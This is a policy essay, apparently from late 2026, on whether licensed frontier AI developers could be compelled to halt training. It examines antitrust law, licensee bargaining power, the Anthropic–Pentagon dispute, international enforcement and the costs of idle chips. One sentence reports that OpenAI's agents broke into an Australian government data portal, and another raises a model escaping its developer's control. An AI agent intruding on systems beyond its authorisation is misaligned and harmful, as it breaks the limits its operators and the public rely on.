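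A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, saying that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend this rule by arguing that competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to halt training could say that their case is different because they are worried about catastrophe, but they would be taking a considerable risk. Companies can face criminal fines, and anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage.

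The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under antitrust law's rule of reason, and it reduces the damages those ventures may owe. But Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, and it gives little protection to companies that agree to do less research.

Arrangements that would make a joint halt trustworthy could also make it easier to prosecute. If AI developers reported their training runs to a shared auditor, they would resemble the European cartonboard makers that reported their sales to a Zurich firm, and a prosecutor could use the reports as evidence.

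If a president informally urged five chief executives to agree on a pause, they would still be exposed to antitrust lawsuits, possibly under a later administration that took a different view. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Court held that such approval gave them no immunity without authority from Congress.

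An order under a statute avoids most of the antitrust problem, because each company obeys the government rather than agreeing with its competitors. A licence condition works similarly. Each company accepts a duty to the regulator when it takes the licence, and the regulator can later send all licensees the same instruction. Companies may also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Amodei has asked for something similar, suggesting government mediation or waivers for coordination that would otherwise be illegal.

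Licensees would still face some antitrust risk if they bargained among themselves, for example by discussing whom to stop first or voting on a restart date. A regulator could reduce this risk by consulting them separately and making the decision itself. An American law would also not protect a company from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

In American courts, an order under a statute would protect twelve unlicensed developers just as well as three licensees.

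### Few developers, but no joint halt

The United States had only about five frontier developers in 2026, well within the range proposed for a licensed tier. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing on the day he published it. But OpenAI stopped in August and September and Anthropic postponed its run in November, each on its own terms. Having few developers was therefore not enough to produce a joint halt, even when several of their leaders said they wanted to slow down.

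Antitrust law is one explanation for why the companies did not halt together, but it could also have been a convenient excuse for those that preferred to continue. The companies disagreed about how dangerous their models were and had no reliable way to check on one another. A licensing scheme could provide the missing legal authority, common triggers for a halt, and inspections. If their absence prevented a joint halt, the cases support regulation in general more than a limit on the number of developers.

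The small number of developers helped the government act quickly. Officials knew which two companies had the models that worried them, and dealt with each separately within a month. With twenty developers at the same level, they would have struggled to find and assess every comparable model. Even with five, they may have missed some. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, yet the order covered only Anthropic's models. A condition in every licence would have let officials restrict both companies' models.

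No government tried to stop a training run in 2026, so nobody knows whether a frontier developer would obey. The nearest comparison is from June, when Anthropic promptly obeyed an order, but the company could keep training, selling its other models and negotiating with officials who said they wanted to strengthen America's lead in AI. OpenAI's pauses did stop training, but the company decided when to start them and when it was safe enough to resume. A six-month halt ordered against a company's own judgement would take away both the freedom Anthropic kept and the control OpenAI had over timing.

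## Whether licensees could refuse a halt or set its terms

A developer that dislikes an order to halt can try to negotiate its terms. It can ask for another week to finish a run, an exemption for security work or an easier test for restarting, and a regulator that needs the developer's goodwill may agree. Such bargaining is probably a bigger danger to a halt than outright refusal.

### Where a licensee's bargaining power comes from

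A government may depend on a licensee's models. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. A government that relies on a model will hesitate to weaken the company that makes it, especially if the law allows only three licensees and so leaves few alternatives.

A licensee knows its own systems better than the regulator does. Even OpenAI's staff needed weeks in August to decide what was safe to restart. An official who has to ask the licensee whether an alarm is false would struggle to dispute the answer. Few outsiders understand frontier training, so the regulator would probably recruit inspectors from the licensees, and some of those inspectors may hope to go back.

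Licensees can also lobby the agency that supervises them, which can come to serve the industry's interests, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves, partly to keep out competitors. Lobbying is easier to organise in a small group. If a looser halt clause were worth $1.2 billion to the whole industry, each of three licensees would gain $400 million, but each of twelve would gain only $100 million and be more tempted to leave the lobbying to others. And if a joint halt is easier for three developers to keep to than for ten, a joint refusal should be too.

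A licence protects its holder from new rivals. After a few years, companies without one will have lost the staff and experience needed to train at the frontier, so a regulator that revoked a licence could not quickly find another company to take it.

### Replacing one licensee and replacing all of them

Suppose three licensees each serve a third of the market and the regulator shuts one down for breaking the rules. The other two would each have to serve 50 percent more customers. With twelve equal licensees, the remaining eleven would each have to serve only 9 percent more. Losing one of three would be awkward but workable, especially if the regulator let the other two rent its idle chips. But if the regulator halted training at all three, nobody would be left to develop better models.

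The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory, roughly measures the difference. It is the average value a party adds on joining an agreement, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Assume that licensed training needs the state's permission and at least one licensee, no matter which. With n licensees, the state completes the agreement whenever it is not the first to join, which happens in n/(n + 1) of the possible orders. That fraction is the state's share of the value, and the licensees divide the rest.

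| Licensees | Their combined share if they bargain separately | Their combined share if they bargain as one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% |
| 12 | 8% | 50% |

A halt pushes licensees towards the situation in the last column because it gives them all the same grievance at the same time. The calculation overstates the state's bargaining power if one licensee is far ahead of the others, because the others are then poor substitutes for it even when they all bargain separately.

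The state has the most bargaining power before it grants any licences. If twelve companies apply for three places, it can replace one that objects to a strict halt clause with any of the other nine. Once it has chosen three and the rest have turned to other work, it has to negotiate with the winners. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change from many bidders to dependence on the chosen one the "fundamental transformation". It is a good reason to put the halt terms in the first licence.

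### What the public would lose

Existing models would keep running during a training halt, so the public would miss only the better models that training might have produced. A government could tolerate that for much longer than a power cut. A licensee could threaten to withdraw its existing models in protest, but withdrawing them would cut off its own income.

The state also needs less cooperation to stop work than to get work done, because it can cut the power to a training cluster but cannot force engineers to do good research.

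But the government may want better models most of all, particularly if a foreign rival is still training. Licensees would also argue that they had to retrain their models to fix security flaws. A permit could allow a small amount of compute for this, measured by inspectors, but each licensee would then have a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as security.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

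The best test so far of a single developer's bargaining power is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

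On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and gave it three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labelling it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on those terms.

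Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, so the government had a substitute ready when a single developer refused.

Replacing Claude took longer. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and the department allowed 180 days to remove them. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, an under secretary emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. Within ten days, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company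 on Mythos. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The government was willing to give up the Claude models it already had, but it wanted the better model almost at once. This is evidence against the idea that a state would patiently go without better models during a halt.

The department also seems to have misunderstood what it had bought. In its memo justifying the designation, it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. So Anthropic had no way to threaten the service the military already had. A regulator with inspectors inside the company would be less likely to make this mistake.

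On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different statute, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The National Law Review explains that the statute in the California case requires "an adversary", whereas the other covers "any person" who manipulates a product. The appeals judges held, by two votes to one, that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their statement that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

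Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

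A licensee could use the courts against a halt in the same way. Anthropic sued on 9 March and had an injunction against the broader measures by 26 March. An injunction that takes 17 days would come too late to affect a two-week pause, but it could end a six-month halt within its first month. The other exclusion stayed in force throughout. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend it, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Judges might see an industry-wide halt differently. A regulator would also be safer relying on a clause about what a developer did or how its model performed than on a judgement about whether the company can be trusted.

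Anthropic feared the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and it still did not give in. A frontier developer can evidently hold out against its own government when it feels strongly enough, even with competitors ready to replace it. But the government wanted Anthropic to permit more, and Anthropic refused for safety reasons. It might well welcome a halt, and in June it promptly obeyed an export-control order that it thought mistaken. The worry is a developer that would resist a halt just as stubbornly because it is sure its own model is safe.

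Some people think no supplier should have this much say. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticises the California decision for overlooking the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" AI vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Whether or not that argument is right about military uses, it applies at least as well to a licensee that wants a say in when it must stop training.

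### Developers and California's AI laws

Developers can also weaken a halt power before it becomes law, though the evidence for this from California is thinner. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A press release on the California State Senate website describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary. Neither bill lets the state halt AI development. Gizmodo called the bills industry-approved and quoted a statement by OpenAI's Chris Lehane promising to support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

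Industry approval alone is weak evidence of capture, since companies sometimes support good laws, and a halt would need competent auditors. Two earlier bills are better evidence. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their largest models, even during training. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* reports that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, revised the legislation and gained support from some AI companies, including Anthropic. The new version, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement.

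The bill that part of the industry was willing to support therefore no longer contained the provision most useful for a halt. Lobbying may not be the main reason, because Newsom had his own objections to SB 1047. Whatever influence the developers had, they had it without licences, so a government would not avoid industry influence by letting anyone develop frontier AI.

### Banks judged too important to fail

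Governments have more experience with large banks. The collapse of one can stop payments and lending, so investors expect the state to rescue it. They therefore lend to it at lower interest rates. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this advantage had recently been worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area.

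Those figures are at the top of a wide range, and the advantage changes with what investors expect the government to do. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office compared banks' borrowing costs using 42 statistical models. All 42 showed larger banks borrowing more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, after allowing for risk. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed larger banks paying more.

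A bank's importance to the economy can also protect it from punishment. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

A training halt more closely resembles the growth cap the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo in 2018, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Fed barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management and risk controls. Wells Fargo kept serving its customers under the cap, which lasted more than seven years. The Fed relaxed the cap in 2020 so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

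So a regulator can keep restrictions on a very important company for years if the public keeps its existing service, though the regulator may make exceptions when it needs the company's help. But other banks were free to grow in Wells Fargo's place, whereas if all licensed developers were halted, no other developer could lawfully take up the work.

### Whether dependent companies are easier to discipline

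Supporters of a closed tier can reply that a company with a valuable licence has more to lose. The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more market power held more capital and took fewer risks. He argued that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, which gave banks less reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer values its licence at V, would gain G by ignoring a halt, and thinks the regulator would respond by revoking the licence with probability r. The developer has a financial reason to obey if r × V is greater than G. Limiting the number of licences raises V, but it can lower r, because the regulator has fewer other companies to rely on.

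In an invented example, a licence might be worth $20 billion in a tier of twelve developers, and the regulator might be 90 percent likely to revoke it if a developer refused a halt, for an expected penalty of $18 billion. In a tier of three, the licence might be worth $100 billion. A developer that refused alone might face an 80 percent chance of losing it, for an expected penalty of $80 billion. If all three refused together, the chance might fall to 10 percent and the expected penalty for each to $10 billion. Under these assumptions, the smaller tier is much better at deterring one developer from refusing but worse at deterring all of them from refusing together.

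A joint refusal might not last, since each licensee could gain by giving in first and taking the others' customers. The regulator could encourage licensees to give in by guaranteeing the licence of the first company to comply, much as antitrust authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses.

### Licence terms that limit bargaining power

With automatic triggers, the regulator doesn't decide whether to halt, so there is less to bargain over. American banking law has used them since 1991, when Congress wanted to stop regulators from giving weak banks more time. As a bank's capital falls through set levels, regulators must impose tighter restrictions, and when its tangible equity drops to 2 percent of its assets, they normally have 90 days to close it or take it over. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the triggers had not prevented heavy losses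 in the financial crisis, partly because capital often falls only after a bank is already in trouble.

An AI trigger that required actual harm would have the same weakness. One based on test results could halt training sooner, but licensees would then argue about the tests instead of the halt. This is another reason to have an outside auditor run the tests.

If permission to train expires after 90 days, delay by the regulator halts training instead of letting it continue. But American administrative law could keep training going. When the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. The Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor in New York ran for several years on this basis after its licence's 2013 expiry date. To prevent this, a statute on AI licences would have to exclude the rule explicitly. Even then, an official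 who had already renewed a permit twenty times might treat the next renewal as routine.

Licence expiry dates also affect the regulator's bargaining position. If the dates are spread over the year, the regulator can negotiate with each company while the others are still available as substitutes, whereas if all the licences end on the same day, it faces the licensees as a group. Staggered expiry therefore suits ordinary negotiations, and a separate clause can let the regulator suspend every licence at once in an emergency.

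The regulator's right to take over a site would apply if a licensee kept training despite a halt. In the United States, this right would need a clear basis in statute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without one. Of the three terms, it is the strongest for stopping a run, because turning off a training cluster takes little expertise. Keeping the company's existing models available to customers is much harder, and most of the people who know how to do it work for the licensee.

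Bank regulators can take over a failed bank on a Friday and reopen its branches on Monday, but they have had decades of practice. To take over an AI developer, a regulator would need operating instructions and access keys from each licensee in advance, and would have to rehearse the takeover with them. It should not assume that the instructions would work. American regulators reviewed the plans that eight of the largest banks had written for their own failure, and announced in 2016 that five were not credible. A takeover would also put officials in charge of the chips and a partly trained model, so the law would have to forbid the government from finishing the training run itself.

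## Whether a licensee's home government would protect it

A regulator can take over a data centre only if the local police, courts and power companies follow its orders. An international licensing body would have no authority over them. It could announce a halt, but it would need American officers to enter a site in Texas and Chinese officers to enter one in Inner Mongolia. If a host state did nothing, or told its company to keep training, the body could do little except report the state's failure to comply.

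Nuclear inspections depend on the host state in the same way. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

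### Two governments, however many companies

Suppose every licensee is in the United States or China. Each government has a 50 percent chance of ordering its companies to stop, and each company has a 95 percent chance of obeying its government. With three companies in each country, the chance of a complete halt is 0.5^2 × 0.95^6, or about 18 percent. With one company in each, the chance is about 23 percent. Licensing fewer companies cannot raise it above 25 percent, the chance that both governments give the order. If there were still six companies but each government were 70 percent likely to give the order, the chance of a complete halt would be 36 percent.

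These figures are invented, and the two governments would watch each other instead of deciding separately. But the figures show why a halt among licensees in two countries is mostly a bargain between their governments. Reducing the number of companies could even make a halt harder. If each government were 45 percent likely to act with one national champion, instead of 50 percent with three, the gain from having fewer companies would disappear.

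Finke considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China in which no member can switch off another's AI development. He concludes that the great powers' main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations. He also expects a government to be more likely to break an agreement that takes away too much of its autonomy.

If all the licensees were American, a halt would depend on one government, and other countries would have to trust it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's pacing plan. He said a few powerful laboratories "based in one country" would set the limits for everyone.

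Sometimes a third government can also stop the training because the data centre is on its territory. Malaysian police, for example, could stop a Chinese company that was training in a rented Malaysian data centre. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in this way. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. If the rule works, more Chinese training may take place inside China, where only Beijing can stop it.

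### Why a licence can strengthen protection

If a treaty licensed two American and two Chinese companies, each company would make up half of its country's lawful frontier programme. Suspending one American licence would leave China with twice as many active licensees as the United States, so Washington would probably treat the suspension as a loss to the country. If the number of licences were not limited, another American developer could take over the suspended company's work.

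The host government would also have approved the company, so officials who agreed that the company's training had become dangerous might have to admit that their inspectors had missed something. Because the government had negotiated for the licence, its diplomats could defend the licence as a national right under the treaty.

A treaty could reduce the first problem by letting a country name a replacement for a suspended licensee. That would help when one company broke the rules, but not in a general halt.

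Licensing can also make it harder for a government to deny responsibility. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. A similar rule for AI would let China hold the US government responsible if an American licensee ignored a halt, without having to prove that officials had encouraged it. The US government might still decide that protecting the licensee was worth the diplomatic damage.

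### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a similar division of authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft, and other countries usually rely on its judgement, but each controls its own airspace.

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, there might be about 15 more fatal MAX crashes over the life of the fleet. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

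| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China | Orders its airlines to stop flying the MAX |
| 11 March 2019 | United States | Tells other countries that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | European Union | Suspends MAX flights in Europe |
| 13 March 2019 | United States | Grounds the MAX, hours after Canada |
| 18 November 2020 | United States | Allows the modified aircraft to fly |
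| 27 January 2021 | European Union | Allows it to fly |
| 2 December 2021 | China | Approves the modifications |

On 12 March the FAA's acting head said that its review gave no basis for grounding the MAX, and Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump to vouch for the aircraft. The FAA grounded it the next day, citing wreckage from the crash site and better satellite data. Foreign pressure may also have mattered, since by then few places still allowed the MAX to fly.

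The home regulator was therefore the last of the three to act, though only by two days. Its failure to act after the first crash was more serious. It had certified the aircraft and let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

The more important difference for AI is that other countries could ground the MAX without American help because it flew to their airports. The European Union could similarly forbid the sale of a dangerous American model in Europe, but it has no such control over a training run in Texas, which takes place outside its territory. Boeing kept building the MAX for ten months after the grounding and had about 400 undelivered aircraft when it suspended production in January 2020. Closing foreign markets did eventually stop production, because airlines pay most of the price on delivery. A frontier developer with a large home market and investors' money could probably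 continue for longer without foreign sales.

The MAX's return to service also shows how hard it would be for countries to resume training together. American Airlines carried passengers on the MAX again in December 2020, but no Chinese airline did until January 2023. China asked for its own changes, and poor trade relations may explain part of the delay. One country could keep the MAX grounded without losing much, but the first to resume training after a halt would put pressure on the rest to follow.

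### Retaliation over European penalties

The United States has threatened trade retaliation to protect its technology companies from measures much milder than a halt. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The following month the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. The Commission had reportedly postponed the decision for several days because its trade commissioner was worried about the American reaction. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs.

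After the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million that December, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named nine possible targets, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer. A European government that demanded a halt at an American licensee might therefore expose its own licensee to US retaliation.

Such threats have had mixed results. The Commission imposed both fines despite the pressure. Canada gave in and dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due.

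These disputes were about taxes, competition and online content, and American officials considered the European and Canadian rules unfair to American companies. Those officials might treat a well-documented danger differently. But Google's fine was only about 3 percent of its parent company's annual profit, and a long halt would cost a frontier developer far more. Unless the United States had agreed to the trigger beforehand, other countries should expect retaliation if they tried to impose a halt on an American company.

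### The American and Chinese positions in autumn 2026

Neither government offered to halt training that autumn. Trump rejected the idea outright, while Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke in general terms about keeping AI under human control.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

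Trump told reporters the day after the visit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". Finke cites an estimate that the lead is about seven months.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it needed watching.

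Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written agreement would restrict only how armies use AI, not training.

The incident channel could help trigger a halt by letting one government warn the other, but the two sides still had to settle its details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and who will be at each end of the channel. OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government data portal. If they had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, American officials would have had to convince Beijing that it was an accident.

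Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December, neither had announced any agreement to limit or halt training, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. The militaries were making slow progress even on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

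The American position could change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, and her party takes control of both houses in January. But to enact a pause, Congress would probably need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto, and it cannot negotiate with China on his behalf.

### Halting together

A government might be willing to stop its own companies from training if its rival did the same. Both would issue their orders at the same hour, admit each other's inspectors, and continue the halt only while the other side complied.

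Whether a government would want to protect its licensee from a halt depends on what it thinks it would gain by continuing alone. Suppose it values a joint halt at 3, a race at 1, and halting while its rival continues at 0. If continuing alone is worth 2, the government should halt whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If continuing alone is worth 4, it does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Inspections help in the first case by making each government more confident that the other will halt. In the second case, they help only if they detect cheating early enough for the rival to respond.

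In September, Trump talked as if the United States were in the second case. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. But a joint halt would stop training in both countries, so it could preserve an existing lead if inspectors learned nothing useful and China did not use the time to catch up in other ways. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

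The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and full pacing or a pause would be the hardest. By December, the United States and China had planned to compare testing methods but had not announced an agreement on even the easiest step, a ban on dangerous uses.

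Governments can reciprocate quickly when they want to. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures, without a treaty or inspections. Both leaders already had good reasons to want those weapons gone, particularly as the Soviet Union was falling apart. By contrast, both governments currently want frontier training runs.

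### Licences that lapse

A treaty could make permission to train expire unless both governments renewed it, so a halt would be required if they disagreed. Suppose each government has an independent 30 percent chance of favouring a halt. The chance that a halt is required is 9 percent if both must agree to order it, but 51 percent if both must agree to let training continue.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a country friendly to Iran could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and the automatic procedure could not make either government enforce them.

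If the United States let an American company keep training after its licence lapsed, it would be openly breaking the treaty instead of merely failing to agree to a halt. This would make protecting the company more embarrassing, though still possible. China could also refuse to renew licences to win a concession on tariffs. If all licences lapsed together, China would have to stop its own companies too, which should discourage this tactic.

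A government could also withdraw from the treaty to protect its company. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. That notice period would also be longer than most emergency pauses, so a government could not lawfully avoid a two-week pause by withdrawing after it began. It would protect a year-long halt much less, because a government could lawfully leave after four months.

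### Cutting off chips

Other countries could respond to a broken halt by refusing to supply chips. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so a few governments acting together could make it hard for almost any country to expand its data centres. Like the threat to withdraw a developer's right to buy chips, cutting off supply would do little to enforce an emergency pause.

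Cutting off chip sales is a weak threat against China, because the United States already restricts them for other reasons, and Chinese officials might doubt that obeying a halt would restore the supply. Offering to sell China more chips could be more persuasive. In November Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. A treaty could make such sales depend on China's compliance, although the extra chips would also let China train larger models after the halt.

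The United States would be harder to punish. Taiwan relies on it for weapons and the Netherlands relies on it for defence through NATO, so neither would lightly cut off an American licensee. China could restrict critical minerals instead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. China was already using those minerals to bargain over trade and chips, so a threat to withhold them over a training halt could easily become part of that dispute.

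### When the danger is at home

Host states do sometimes stop their own companies quickly. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, without waiting for foreign regulators. It later limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, and kept that limit until October 2025. Nobody died in the Portland accident, yet the FAA had let the MAX keep flying after an earlier crash killed 189 people in Indonesia. The agency had learned from criticism in 2019, and the missing panel was easy to understand. But it probably also mattered that the passengers were over an American city.

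China has been at least as willing to stop its companies. In November 2020 its regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's main ride-hailing service, and kept it from registering new users for about 18 months. Officials saw a threat to financial stability in Ant's case and to data security in Didi's. Both companies had also challenged the government's authority, which the Communist Party may have considered the greater danger.

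The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 fits this pattern, since officials worried that foreigners might misuse its models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had GPT-5.6 delayed because they found similar capabilities in it. But neither step restricted training, so a government can protect itself this way without accepting a halt.

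A host state is therefore most likely to stop a licensee when the model threatens the state's own people or power, as a model escaping its developer's control would. It is much less likely to act when the danger falls mainly on other countries, or when the model could give it a military advantage. An international inspectorate could make the state more likely to act by giving its evidence first to the state's security officials, who are most likely to persuade their government that the model endangers their own country.

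## What it costs to stop a programme that was permitted

A government that agrees a licensee's model is dangerous may still hesitate to stop the training because of the consequences. The licensee has bought chips that lose value while they sit idle. It may sue, because it spent the money after the government gave it a permit. Its researchers may leave. The officials who approved the work would also have to explain why they now think it is too dangerous to continue.

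Officials face fewer of these problems when they stop a secret programme, because nobody had a right to run it. A licence gives a developer that right, so licensing could make a halt harder to order even if it makes the halt easier to carry out.

### Idle chips

Suppose a training cluster costs $40 billion and its owner writes it off evenly over five years, or 260 weeks. Each idle week then costs about $154 million. If the owner can recover 70 percent of that value by using the chips to serve existing models, the loss falls to about $46 million a week. A two-week emergency pause would then cost about $92 million, and a six-month halt about $1.2 billion.

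Chivers (2025), in *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*, reports prices for two real deals of about this size.

| Equipment | Price | Loss per idle week | Loss if 70 percent is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative cluster | $40 billion | $154 million | $46 million |
| Two Oracle data centres for OpenAI | $38 billion | $146 million | $44 million |
| A million Google chips for Anthropic | $35 billion | $135 million | $40 million |

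The five-year life is an assumption in every row. Anthropic also rents its Google chips, so the contract would determine whether Anthropic had to keep paying for them during a halt or whether Google had to find other customers.

The real losses could be larger. Chips tend to lose value fastest when they are new. If the $40 billion cluster lost 35 percent of its value in the first year, each idle week that year would cost about $269 million. An owner that had borrowed the whole price at 7 percent would also owe about $54 million a week in interest. Switching the chips off would save only about $10 million a week in electricity for a data centre drawing 1 gigawatt at $60 per megawatt-hour.

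The 70 percent figure is the most doubtful. A licensee that stopped training alone could probably sell its spare computing power, but if all the licensees stopped together, they would all try to sell at once and prices would fall. If a licensee recovered only 40 percent, its loss would double to about $92 million a week.

These costs also affect whether a licensee obeys a halt. The largest fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, comes to $140 million a week. That is less than the cost of leaving the illustrative cluster completely idle, but three times the cost if the chips can serve customers. A halt that lets licensees keep selling their existing models should therefore be much easier to enforce. However, none of these figures includes what a developer might gain by finishing a better model before its competitors.

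### Germany's nuclear moratorium

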